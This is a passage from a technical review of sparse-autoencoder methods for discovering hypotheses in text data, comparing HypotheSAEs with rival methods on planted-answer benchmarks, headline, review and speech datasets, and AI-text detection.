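Precision is the share of texts with an active latent that contain the concept, recall is the share of texts with the concept in which the latent is active, and $p_0$ has the same meaning as before.

Movva and colleagues call this a triangle inequality. If the latent is close to the outcome and the concept is close to the latent, the concept cannot be very far from the outcome.

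Take 10,000 invented texts and a latent with a separation score of 0.20, precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.85. The latent and the concept are each absent from about 95% of the texts:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 425 | 47 |
| Concept absent | 75 | 9,453 |

The 500 texts with an active latent and the 472 texts with the concept have 425 in common. The proof first compares the average outcomes of these two groups. Since every outcome lies between 0 and 1, the mismatched texts can make the averages differ by at most 0.15, which is 1 minus the lower of precision and recall. The proof then compares the averages for the remaining texts. There the same mismatches are a small share of some 9,500 texts, so they add at most 0.15 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.008. The total is 0.158, which equals 0.15 / 0.95. The guarantee for the concept is therefore 0.20 − 0.158,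 or about 0.04, which is only a fifth of the original effect even though most people would call the label good.

The worst case is possible. Suppose the outcome is whether a text went viral, and only 100 texts did, all among the 500 on which the latent is active. If 75 of these are the 75 active texts that lack the concept, the latent scores 0.20 but the concept scores only 0.045. The latent was also responding to something its label left out, and that was what mattered for going viral. If the viral texts are instead spread evenly over the 500, the concept scores 0.18. The proposition does not distinguish between these two cases.

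Effects on headlines range from 0.09 to 0.26, and most are too small for the guarantee to be useful, because with a label like the one in the example there is no guarantee for a latent that scores below 0.158. Guaranteeing that at least half of an effect of 0.10 is kept would require precision and recall both above 0.95. Restaurant reviews are an easier case because their significant concepts separate ratings by 1.1 to 2.5 stars on a five-star scale, or roughly 0.28 to 0.63 when rescaled to 0 to 1.

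An analyst also usually doesn't know the precision that the formula requires. Movva and colleagues score labels on texts that activate a latent strongly or weakly, but not on the great majority that don't activate it at all. If the concept appeared in 2% of the inactive texts in the table, or 190 texts instead of 47, precision would fall to 0.69 and the gap would grow to 0.33, which is larger than the whole effect. The latent's own score is also uncertain, and it is probably too high because the procedure picks the latents that looked most predictive in the training data.

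A held-out test avoids these problems by measuring the concept's separation directly. With 10,000 new texts, half of them positive, and a concept that occurs in 500, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.045, less than a third of the gap in the example. The result depends on the judge applying the concept correctly, but not on what the latent was responding to.

### Objections to the distinction

Peng and colleagues distinguished discovery from detection after the results were in, when it is easy to find a distinction that separates successes from failures. One of the two successes they describe at length is also their own method. However, the information argument doesn't depend on the experimental results, and others had noticed the pattern earlier. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, copied an exchange about the Google DeepMind results into the comments on that post. In the exchange, Neel Nanda,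 one of the post's authors, judged that most of the good applications of SAEs were in hypothesis generation and discovery, but considered this a weaker claim than the original hopes for the method.

They also do not claim a sharp line between discovery and work on known concepts. They cite a growing number of positive results on known concepts and expect more work there to be useful, which is broadly consistent with the steering result by Jørgensen and Hansen. But this concession makes the position harder to refute, because if SAEs may either succeed or fail on known concepts, only discovery tasks can count against it. The position would be weakened if a method without an SAE found as many true and unforeseen concepts using no more resources.

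Another objection is that the most important problems may involve known concepts. Peng and colleagues reply with a list of open questions from several fields, such as which symptoms in medical records predict how patients fare, what information judges use in bail decisions, and which features of an application sway a language model that screens candidates. Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability research to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and more to cases where the concern is known but good data is hard to get. One such case is telling whether a model's answer is the one it represents as correct or the one it predicts a person will accept. This disagreement is about how interpretability researchers should spend their time, and doesn't change the need for discovery in dataset analysis, for example when a political scientist has 100,000 speeches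 and no hypothesis.

The most important objection for data analysis is that other tools, sometimes even an ordinary probe, can also propose unknown concepts. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a latent for punctuation led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was most active on punctuation, so they could have reached the same conclusion without the SAE. Kantamneni and Engels add that the SAE was considerably easier to use, and that the probe would probably have missed the artefact if it had been only the second or third most important difference. A probe combines everything useful for the task into one direction, while an SAE splits it into parts.

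A capable language model is a stronger alternative. It can read a batch of popular and unpopular headlines and suggest what sets them apart, with no training and no access to activations. Movva and colleagues answer that a model can consider only a limited number of examples at a time, and that checking all its suggestions against every text takes far more computation than selecting latents. They and Peng and colleagues also point to tests in which the SAE method beat language models that proposed hypotheses directly. But those tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models can read more text and reason about it better. The objection about computation will probably remain true for longer than the one about limited reading, although checking suggestions on a sample of texts will often be enough.

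Theory alone cannot establish whether an SAE's or a language model's list of candidates will contain the concept that matters. An SAE learns whatever helps it to reconstruct its input, so a concept that makes little difference to the embeddings may get no latent even if it strongly predicts the outcome. The loss of 0.08 in AUC on headlines shows that the embeddings held useful information that the latents did not capture. A language model may miss different concepts, for example if it tends to propose explanations that sound plausible over odd ones that are true. To find out which method misses less, researchers need datasets in which they already know the relevant concepts.

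## Tests in which the right answer was planted in advance

To measure what a method misses, researchers can build a dataset around a known pattern, run the method without specifying the pattern, and compare the resulting hypotheses with it.

### Three rival methods

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three methods that do not use an SAE.

BERTopic is a topic model that compresses the dense embeddings, clusters texts that lie close together, and lists the words typical of each cluster. Movva and colleagues used the Lasso to pick the clusters that best predicted the label, and had a language model name them. This procedure is close to their own, except that a text belongs to one cluster but can activate several latents.

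NLParam trains a neural network to predict the label from the embeddings through a narrow layer of neurons. A language model then describes what each neuron responds to, and NLParam keeps a description only if judging every training text against it improves the prediction. Movva and colleagues ran ten rounds of this procedure.

In HypoGeniC, a language model reads labelled examples and proposes hypotheses directly. The program scores the hypotheses by how well they predict the labels, and the model then proposes new ones based on the examples the current ones get wrong.

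NLParam and HypoGeniC are expensive because a language model has to check their hypotheses against every training text. Movva and colleagues allowed each rival up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own method, which was enough to use all the training texts in the tests with planted answers. HypoGeniC was still at a disadvantage because by default it proposes hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, while the other methods used the stronger GPT-4o.

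### Topics of Wikipedia articles and US bills

The first dataset has 11,979 Wikipedia articles, which Wikipedia's editors had sorted into 69 narrow categories, such as episodes of *The Simpsons*. The second has about 21,000 bills from the US Congress, sorted into 70 subtopics, such as the tax code. In each dataset, Movva and colleagues labelled a text 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common categories, and 0 otherwise. 15% of the articles and 24% of the bills were labelled 1. A harder version of the Wikipedia test used the 15 most common categories.

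The methods received the texts and the labels but not the categories. To succeed on Wikipedia, a method had to identify the categories of the positive articles, such as *Simpsons* episodes, Atlantic cyclones and roads in the north-eastern United States. Movva and colleagues set each method to return exactly as many hypotheses as there were categories, a number that an analyst with real data would not know.

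To score the results, an LLM judge marked whether each hypothesis applied to each of 2,000 held-out texts. The Hungarian algorithm then paired hypotheses with true categories one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total correlation between the judge's marks and category membership. One-to-one pairing prevents a method from scoring twice by stating the same topic in two ways. Each pair's F1 score measures how well the judge's marks agree with the true category. GPT-4o also scored each pair's surface similarity, giving 1 if the wordings of the hypothesis and the category meant the same, 0.5 if they were related and 0 otherwise.

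| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics (F1 / surface) | Wikipedia, 15 topics (F1 / surface) | Bills, 5 topics (F1 / surface) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.78 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.88 |
| NLParam | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.50 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.30 |

The average F1 was 0.58, but scores varied widely. The hypothesis about *Simpsons* episodes scored 0.92. One about New York State Routes scored 0.71, although it was too narrow for the category of north-eastern roads. "Is about a historical battle" scored only 0.36, because the category included only battles from 1800 onwards. "Is about hurricanes or tropical storms" got full marks for its wording even though the category covered only Atlantic storms, but its F1 was 0.52. An analyst would have recognised all five topics from these hypotheses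 but misjudged what most of the categories included.

BERTopic did worse on Wikipedia partly because it produced redundant hypotheses about state highways and none about battles. On bills it was almost level on F1 and ahead on surface similarity, 0.88 to 0.78. This kind of test suits a topic model because the hidden categories are topics. A method that puts each text in one cluster should find it much harder to detect a concept that cuts across subjects, such as asking the reader a question, but these datasets contain no such concepts.

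The other two methods did far worse, probably in part because of how the label was built. Cartoons and cyclones have nothing in common, so a language model that looks for a shared property of the positive examples will struggle to find one. Training a neuron only to predict the label also does nothing to separate the two topics. HypotheSAEs and BERTopic both organise the texts before they use the label. The design is reasonable, because real outcomes can also have several unrelated causes, but it favours methods that organise the texts first.

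HypotheSAEs had a further advantage because Movva and colleagues matched the breadth of its labels to the known categories, whereas they tuned BERTopic's minimum cluster size by how well the clusters predicted the target label.

### When the planted differences compete

In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu and colleagues built a harder test from the same collection of bills. They assembled two sets of 1,200 bill summaries with six planted differences between them. For example, the health bills in one set might be about mental health and those in the other about the drug industry. Only the three differences within social policy counted, and each method could return three hypotheses. In the hardest version, social policy bills made up a fifth of the first set and four fifths of the second.

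They also measured an upper and a lower reference point, which Movva and colleagues had not done. For the upper one, a language model was given 20 examples correctly sorted into the two sides of each true difference, and its surface similarity was between 0.72 and 0.75. For the lower one, the model was given 20 texts split at random. It still scored between 0.28 and 0.40, because naming any common subject of bills raises the score somewhat. The usable part of the scale is therefore much narrower than 0 to 1. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but HypoGeniC's 0.30 on bills may be little better than guessing, and the two leading methods' 0.78 and 0.88 may be close to the practical maximum.

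When social policy made up half of each set, ordinary Lasso selection from SAE latents scored 0.56 on surface similarity. In the two versions where social policy was rarer in the first set, the score fell to 0.38 and 0.39, about the same as for random splits. Xu and colleagues' method for this situation, which uses the topic of each bill, scored at least 0.70 in every version. Ordinary Lasso had no information about which topic mattered, so some of its hypotheses may have described real differences in economic policy, for which it received no credit. Its low scores are therefore more a sign that its hypotheses could be irrelevant than that they could be false.

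Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 read 100 texts from each set and propose differences directly. The surface similarity of its proposals was about 0.33 in the even version and below 0.07 in the hardest. This method beat the ordinary Lasso only once, in the even version when each text carried a note of its topic, with an F1 of 0.41 against 0.39. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 did not consistently improve the results, which is evidence that the SAE's advantage over direct prompting did not depend on the weak models of 2024. However, they chose the SAE's size by comparing its hypotheses with the true answers on validation data, and did not tune the prompting method for each condition.

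Other benchmarks from 2026 add little on this question. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) uses OpenHypBench to test the discovery of planted mechanisms, but OpenHypBench covers tabular data, and none of the paper's eight baselines uses an SAE. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) ran HypotheSAEs on HypoBench in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*. It was less accurate than HypoGeniC on all five tasks when GPT-4o made the predictions, but those tasks are small and have real labels instead of planted ones.

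### Film genres and tones of voice

Jiang and colleagues planted answers for corpus comparison in two ways. They compared film descriptions from one known genre with 500 from outside it. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot replies in 13 different tones, such as "friendly and personable", and compared each rewritten set with the originals. Both sets in the second test answer the same questions, so the method has to detect differences in style rather than subject matter.

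They scored the five latents with the largest differences in frequency, using the SAE's original labels and skipping the later steps of relabelling and summarising. GPT-5 compared each label with the true genre or tone and gave it 1, 0.5 or 0. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. For casual replies, the top latent was about slang and informal speech, which scored 1. For organised replies, it was about "Q/A transition points in educational content", which scored 0.5. For imaginative replies, it was about groups gathering to share stories, which scored 0.

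As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave both sets of texts to GPT-5 and asked it to describe the main difference between them in one sentence. GPT-5 scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones, so the SAE was clearly worse on genres and about level on tones. When two small sets of text have one large difference, a strong language model can find it by reading them, and an SAE adds little.

These scores also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Movva and colleagues instructed their judge to treat "sports" and "a sports team recruiting new members" as only related. Jiang and colleagues adapted the prompt and counted the same pair as a match. Their prompt also tells the judge to use the closest item when a description lists several, so one good latent among the five may be enough for a full score, while the baseline had only one sentence. The 0.75 and 0.80 are therefore not comparable with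 the surface similarities for Wikipedia and bills, and they probably overstate the SAE's performance somewhat.

### Ten odd texts among a thousand

To test whether SAEs could find correlations, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts written by a language model among 990 from the Pile. They used three kinds of text: Croatian with many emojis, rules of baseball explained in slang, and conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The last kind contains two correlations, because economics appears with both an academic tone and a conservative slant. The SAE method searched for pairs of latents with high NPMI and dissimilar labels, and it found pairs relevant to all the planted correlations.

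Jiang and colleagues compared counting latents with a language model that read all 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations between meaningfully different features. The order of the texts does not affect latent counts, but it did affect the model's answers. When the researchers shuffled the texts ten times and asked again each time, the model found the planted correlations in some orders and missed them in others, even at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its answers.

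A repeat of the test used 10,000 texts, of which between 0.1% and 1% were planted. The SAE method again recovered the correlations. The language model could not read the whole corpus at once, so it read ten batches of 1,000. With 1% planted, it reported the correlation between baseball and slang in all ten batches, but the one between Croatian and emojis in only one. With 0.2% planted, it found only the correlation between economics and conservatism, in a single batch. At that rate a batch contains only about two of the planted texts, while the SAE method can count all twenty across the corpus. Models that can read more text at once should do better, though the shuffling test suggests that fitting everything into one prompt is not enough.

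The planted patterns have unusually few exceptions, which suits NPMI. Croatian is rare in the Pile, so nearly every Croatian text in the test had emojis. Many biases that an auditor would care about are weaker. Suppose two concepts each occur in 20% of 10,000 documents and appear together in 600, when 400 would be expected by chance. That excess is far too large to be an accident, but the NPMI is only 0.14. Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs above 0.8 in the larger test. The experiment therefore shows that the method finds rare concepts that almost always occur together, but it doesn't show how the method handles common concepts with a moderate association.

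Jiang and colleagues also knew what to look for. They counted a pair as relevant if its labels contained certain keywords, which for the Croatian texts were "Russian" or "Slavic" together with "emoji". The share of relevant pairs on the list fell as the planted texts became rarer. Someone without the keywords would have to read through the list and notice that a relevant pair was odd, and the test did not measure whether people can do that.

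### A behaviour planted in a language model

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for a behaviour planted in a model instead of a pattern planted in a text collection. They used two fine-tuned models, one trained to give risky financial advice and one to assume that the user is female, and compared each model's replies to 1,000 ordinary user prompts with the original model's replies. For one method, they adapted the SAE procedure by Jiang and colleagues. In the other, a language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and a program clustered these differences into hypotheses.

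Both methods found the harmful advice. The language model described it as "unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while the SAE method described it less directly, as oversimplified or overconfident solutions. Only the language-model method found that the fine-tuned model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496. Kempf and colleagues had not planted this difference, which was a side effect of the fine-tuning, but they confirmed it by measuring the replies.

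Neither method found the assumption that the user was female. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the prompts gave the model any occasion to reveal this assumption, and that even on those it did so rarely and inconsistently. The assumption hardly appeared in the text, so this failure is weak evidence against either method.

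## Predicting labels on held-out text: headlines, reviews and speeches

No list of true hypotheses exists for real outcomes such as clicks, but researchers can check whether a hypothesis formed on some texts predicts the outcome on others. Movva and colleagues did this with three datasets that earlier researchers had studied closely.

### Three datasets and one test

The first dataset comes from Upworthy, which showed each visitor one of several headlines for an article at random and recorded the clicks. Movva and colleagues took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each of about 14,000 such experiments. The task is to predict which headline in each pair had the higher click rate. They trained on 8,800 pairs, used 1,000 for validation and held out a large share, 4,400, so that the test could detect small effects.

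The second dataset consists of Yelp restaurant reviews rated from one to five stars, with 200,000 for training and 10,000 each for validation and the final test. The third contains speeches from the 109th US Congress (January 2005 to January 2007), and the outcome to predict is the speaker's party. Movva and colleagues cut long speeches into ten-sentence excerpts and kept at most five per speech. This gave them 114,000 excerpts for training, 16,000 for validation and 12,000 held out, with only one excerpt per speech in the held-out set.

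HypotheSAEs and the three other methods from the planted tests (BERTopic, NLParam and HypoGeniC) each returned 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In the final regression on all 20 concepts, Movva and colleagues counted a hypothesis as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025, the usual 0.05 divided by 20 (the Bonferroni correction). A hypothesis that repeats another should add little to the regression and miss this threshold, so the number of significant hypotheses is meant to measure how many different things a method found.

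| Method | Headlines: significant / AUC | Yelp: significant / R² | Congress: significant / AUC | Significant in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 / 0.69 | 15 / 0.76 | 15 / 0.70 | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5 / 0.66 | 11 / 0.58 | 8 / 0.65 | 24 of 60 |
| BERTopic | 1 / 0.62 | 12 / 0.65 | 10 / 0.64 | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 / 0.65 | 12 / 0.78 | 5 / 0.68 | 20 of 60 |

The AUC and R² come from all 20 hypotheses together, and R² is the share of the variation in ratings that they explain. HypotheSAEs produced the largest number of significant hypotheses on every dataset and predicted better than the other methods in eight of nine comparisons.

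BERTopic did worst on headlines, where only one of its 20 hypotheses was significant. That is expected of a topic model, because both headlines in a pair advertise the same article and differ mainly in how they present it. NLParam and HypoGeniC were at a disadvantage on Yelp and Congress, where they used only 20,000 training texts to limit cost. But on headlines they had the full training set and still found far fewer significant hypotheses than the sparse autoencoder method.

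### What the hypotheses were about

The table below gives some of the significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs. The difference is the concept's signed separation score. For speeches, a positive difference means that more of the speakers were Republicans.

| Dataset | Concept | Difference | Predictive power alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | Mentions photography or images | +0.26 | AUC 0.51 |
| Headlines | Refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 | AUC 0.56 |
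| Headlines | Asks the reader a question | −0.12 | AUC 0.53 |
| Headlines | Mentions actions that benefit a community | −0.16 | AUC 0.53 |
| Yelp | Mentions plans to return | +1.20 stars | R² 0.17 |
| Yelp | Complains about service, staff or management | −2.25 stars | R² 0.61 |
| Yelp | Mentions food poisoning | −2.32 stars | R² 0.02 |
| Congress | Contains "I ask unanimous consent" | +0.30 | AUC 0.53 |
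| Congress | Discusses illegal immigration | +0.15 | AUC 0.51 |
| Congress | Criticises government policies or actions | −0.29 | AUC 0.63 |
| Congress | Criticises tax breaks for the wealthy | −0.44 | AUC 0.52 |

A large difference can go with almost no predictive power if the concept is rare. For an outcome that splits the texts about evenly, a single yes-or-no concept with separation $S$ that occurs in a share $p$ of texts has

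$$\mathrm{AUC} = 0.5 + 2\,\lvert S\rvert\,p(1-p)$$

Solving this for $p$ suggests that about 2% of the excerpts criticise tax breaks for the wealthy, and about a third criticise the government. Criticism of the government is far more useful for guessing the party of a random speaker, even though criticism of tax breaks for the wealthy is a much stronger sign of party when it appears.

Some of the 45 significant hypotheses overlap. Of the 15 from Yelp, six are complaints about staff or service, including "rude or aggressive behavior" and "rude or unprofessional behavior". With 10,000 held-out reviews, the regression can detect even the small amount that one of these adds to the other, so significance does not guarantee 15 separate findings. A hypothesis can also be significant when its raw difference is negligible. Speeches that discuss economic growth came from Republicans only one percentage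 point more often than other speeches did, and the concept was significant only because the regression held the other 19 hypotheses constant.

HypotheSAEs lost one comparison, on Yelp, where its hypotheses explained 76% of the variation in ratings and HypoGeniC's explained 78%. Movva and colleagues reply that HypoGeniC's best predictors nearly restate the rating. One of them, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", explains 67% by itself, but a restaurant owner learns nothing from hearing that disappointed customers give low ratings. This is a fair point, but it also applies to some of HypotheSAEs' hypotheses. Complaints about service, staff or management explain 61% of the variation in Yelp ratings, and in the congressional speeches "criticizes Republican leadership or policies" identifies Democrats almost by definition. Hypotheses like these raise predictive scores,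 so the scores are a poor guide to how informative a list is.

Movva and colleagues also traced which step lost predictive information. On Yelp, R² fell by 0.06 at the last step, when the judge's answers replaced the activations of the 20 selected latents. On Congress, the only loss came from cutting 4,096 latents down to 20, so there were probably more predictive latents to find. When they asked for 100 hypotheses, 33 were significant.

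They then tested whether the results went beyond earlier work on the same data, including studies based on word counts and emotion dictionaries. The most similar method was that of Batista and Ross, who had a language model propose hypotheses about the Upworthy headlines and validated five of them with human annotators. Those five had an AUC of 0.59 on the held-out pairs. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant.

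### How much of this is due to the SAE

HypotheSAEs differs from its rivals in several ways, including how it selects features and writes and checks labels. To isolate the SAE's contribution, Movva and colleagues tested three variants that replaced only the SAE. One applied the Lasso to the 1,536 raw entries of the dense embedding. Another first compressed the embedding to 256 principal components, the directions along which the texts vary most. The third trained a network to predict the outcome through a bottleneck layer of 20 neurons and labelled those neurons.

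| Source of the features | Significant hypotheses | Average predictive score | Average label fidelity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 of 60 | 0.717 | 0.84 |
| Raw embedding | 30 of 60 | 0.706 | 0.55 |
| Supervised bottleneck | 27 of 60 | 0.699 | 0.64 |
| Principal components | 23 of 60 | 0.697 | 0.55 |

The SAE hardly improved prediction, raising the average score (a mix of AUC and R²) by only 0.011 over raw embeddings. But it produced half again as many significant hypotheses, and its labels described the features much better. Movva and colleagues found that the other variants tended to produce generic labels, which overlap.

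Even the variant with raw embeddings produced 30 significant hypotheses, more than any rival method (NLParam had 24). Some of the advantage in the main comparison therefore comes from the selection and labelling steps, which would work without an SAE. The counts have no error margins, so the order of the three variants may be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 30 and 45.

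Good labels mattered more for prediction than the choice of features. In the experiment with ten labels for each of 20 Yelp latents, the best-scoring labels together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, compared with 61% for the worst-scoring ones. The best-scoring label predicted ratings better than the worst-scoring one for 17 of the 20 latents. Choosing the best of three labels instead of writing one raised the F1 score by 0.04, but going from three to five added only 0.01. Giving the labelling model a ranked list of texts with their activation values, instead of two groups, lowered the F1 score by 0.06. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't help, though Movva and colleagues thought that newer reasoning models might do better.

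### Ratings and costs

Three computational social scientists who were not among the authors rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches in random order. They answered yes or no on whether each hypothesis helped them understand what predicts the outcome and whether its meaning was clear enough to apply to new texts. By majority vote, they rated 24 of the 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs as helpful, 29 as interpretable and 23 as both. BERTopic came second with seven.

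But BERTopic had only 11 significant hypotheses on these two datasets, so 64% of them passed, against 77% for HypotheSAEs. The methods differ much more in how many good hypotheses they produce than in how good a typical one is. Movva and colleagues left out Yelp to save the raters work, and the near-duplicates there might have lowered the score.

On the congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 at January 2025 prices. HypoGeniC took nearly ten hours and cost $11.02, and NLParam took 15 hours and cost $69.92, even though both used less than a fifth of the training excerpts. Running either on all 200,000 Yelp reviews would have taken 78 hours and cost more than $500. BERTopic was the fastest and cheapest of the four, at three minutes and $0.19. Aoversion of HypotheSAEs that writes one label per latent and skips the fidelity check cost only $0.15 on the speeches, and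 still produced 14 significant hypotheses with the same AUC.

### Reruns with newer models

All four methods used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024. Movva and colleagues' software now defaults to GPT-5.2 for labels and GPT-5-mini as the judge, but its guide includes no new comparison with the other methods. Nobody seems to have repeated all three trials with the strongest models of 2026.

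Sengupta and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, generate hypotheses with both HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC, and used GPT-4o to make most of the predictions. With 40,000 congressional speeches for training, HypotheSAEs reached 73.9% accuracy and HypoGeniC 72.6%. On a headline task with fewer than 1,000 examples, HypoGeniC did better, with 63.2% against 61.9% for HypotheSAEs. These results are consistent with the advice that a newly trained SAE needs many texts. They also suggest that on large corpora the two methods may now be closer in performance than they were in the original trial.

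GPT-4o also predicted the labels without any hypotheses, reasoning step by step, and scored 73.7% on speeches and 68.2% on headlines. Using the SAE's hypotheses was barely better than this on speeches and clearly worse on headlines.

Sengupta and colleagues built a stronger competitor, ExperiGen, in which one language-model agent proposes a hypothesis and another tests it, writing its own code and controlling for other variables. The first agent then uses the result to revise the hypothesis. ExperiGen reached 79.4% on speeches and 70% on headlines, and across tasks it found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as the earlier methods. It can also use information outside the text, such as the order of replies in an online debate, which an SAE trained on the replies can't access. In one dataset of debates, it found that people who were among the first to reply to a post changed the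 author's mind 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for others. Sengupta and colleagues tested their own method, as Movva and colleagues did, but their results are the best evidence so far that an agent without an SAE can do better at this task.

### Association, cause and the judge's errors

One hypothesis about the speeches predicted well but was misleading. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a request to skip the normal procedure if nobody objects, was the strongest sign of a Republican speaker that HypotheSAEs found. Sengupta and colleagues point out that the majority party is the main user of the phrase. In their version of the data, 95% of speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The phrase lost its predictive power once they controlled for the session, and in sessions with a Democratic majority it was a sign of a Democratic speaker.

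Testing on held-out speeches from the same Congress cannot reveal this problem, because the same party was in the majority when the training speeches were given. The next two strongest signs of a Republican speaker, Senate hearings and the scheduling of votes, are also procedural and may have the same explanation. Criticism of government policies may likewise be a sign of the opposition party rather than of Democrats in particular.

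The Upworthy headlines are a better case because the site assigned them to readers at random. If one headline in a pair reliably drew more clicks, its wording was the reason. But Upworthy did not randomise the concepts. Its editors wrote the headlines, and those that mention surprise may also be longer or more emotional, or may hold back more of the story. The regression controls only for the 19 other concepts on the list. Isolating the effect of surprise would require pairs of headlines that differ only in that respect. The effect sizes are also hard to translate into clicks, because each pair contains the best and the worst headline of an experiment and the outcome records only which one drew more clicks.

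All these results depend on how GPT-4o-mini read the texts. Random errors by a judge usually make an effect look smaller than it is, but errors correlated with the outcome can make it look larger. For example, a judge might find "rude staff" in a furious review on weak evidence, and furious reviews have low ratings. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a Qwen3 model on 600 pairs of a bill summary and a hypothesis, and the two gave the same answer in 95.3% of cases. This suggests that the choice between these models matters little, but both could share the same mistakes. When most concepts are absent from most texts, two judges will also agree often just by answering no.

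### Classrooms and medical records

Xu and colleagues tried to deal with the procedural speeches by separating them from policy discussion and searching for differences that hold within the two groups, as described earlier. They also applied the method to transcripts of US maths lessons from 2010 to 2013. The outcome was an expert rating of how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes, and the covariate was how much of the talk concerned managing behaviour.

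One hypothesis from the ordinary Lasso was that teachers in the better-rated group more often asked pupils to explain their reasoning in multi-step fraction problems, often after a wrong answer. This was 24.7 percentage points more common there than in the low-rated group. The hypothesis is credible but close to what the raters were scoring. Some other hypotheses were about handing out materials or getting pupils to line up. When Xu and colleagues accounted for behaviour management, seven of the ten hypotheses stayed roughly the same and three were new. One new hypothesis was that teachers in the better-rated group check in with individual pupils, which was 20.6 points more common there. Another, about long discussions of units of weight, differed by only 0.6 points between the groups.

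Two education researchers and two social scientists who knew US politics rated how helpful the hypotheses were on a scale from 1 to 5. For lessons, the hypotheses that only the new method found averaged 3.00, and those that only the ordinary Lasso found averaged 2.33. For speeches, the averages were 3.25 and 2.75. With only five hypotheses per method and two raters each, this is weak evidence that the covariate helps. The ratings do suggest that specialists find such hypotheses moderately useful, which is less encouraging than the result of 24 out of 30.

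Movva and colleagues also suggested applying the method to clinical notes, for example to find out what predicts cancer, but no such study seems to have appeared yet. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) used a related kind of data, sequences of medical codes from outpatient and intensive-care records, which they passed through a small model trained on such sequences. Only 21% of the latents reappeared when they retrained the SAE from a different random start, and they advise treating individual latents as illustrations. A doctor looking for risk factors would want more stable latents, or a separate test of each hypothesis on new patients.

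### Telling AI text from human text

Detecting AI-written text is also label prediction, and people want reasons for the verdict because a wrong one can harm a student or an author. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors from the latents of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They max-pooled the latents at four layers, had another model label them, and discarded every latent whose label scored below 0.7 for fidelity. They then used the remaining latents to classify documents with an L1-penalised logistic regression.

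They trained on 610,000 documents written by people and 41 language models, and tested on similar documents and on three collections of a different kind. The table gives the AUC.

| Detector | Similar texts | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of grammar, punctuation and function words | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
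| Latents of an off-the-shelf SAE | 0.952 | 0.938 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Latents of an SAE adapted to these texts | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Latents of an SAE for the fine-tuned detector | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.824 | 0.920 |

The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of text but did much worse on the COLING test set, where the adapted SAE still performed well. When each detector is set to wrongly flag 5% of human-written texts, the adapted SAE detects 89% of the AI texts in that set and the fine-tuned model detects 53%.

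This result may not contradict Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes gain nothing on unfamiliar texts, because the baselines differed. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with simple probes on the same activations, whereas Dugan and colleagues compared them mainly with a fully fine-tuned network, which may have overfitted the training data. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the base model already separates AI text from human text after its normal training. If so, an ordinary probe on the base model might generalise just as well, and the SAE's contribution would be the readable labels.

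Those labels were useful when the researchers turned to reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. Every detector they trained was almost perfect, even the one that counts grammar and punctuation, so they suspected that the dataset contained giveaways. They used the latents to find them. Double colons after a bold heading appeared in about 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. The word "thorough" was typical of Llama, while human reviewers more often began sentences with "I" and hedged with "seems". On the mixed collection, the off-the-shelf SAE relied heavily on HTML code and software licences, which indicate where a text came from more than who wrote it. An auditor has to see a formatting habit before deciding whether it counts as a fair clue, which Dugan and colleagues describe as a matter of judgement.

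These detectors classify texts with the latents themselves, whereas the final test in HypotheSAEs uses only the wording of the labels. Dugan and colleagues therefore tested the labels by asking Gemini to rewrite documents with one labelled concept removed at a time. They then compared the change in the detector's output with the latent's calculated contribution. For the latents that passed the label filter, the rank correlation was about 0.8 on the peer reviews but 0.41 to 0.62 on the mixed collection. Unlike the results for reviews and speeches, this is causal evidence, though only about what changes the detector's output.

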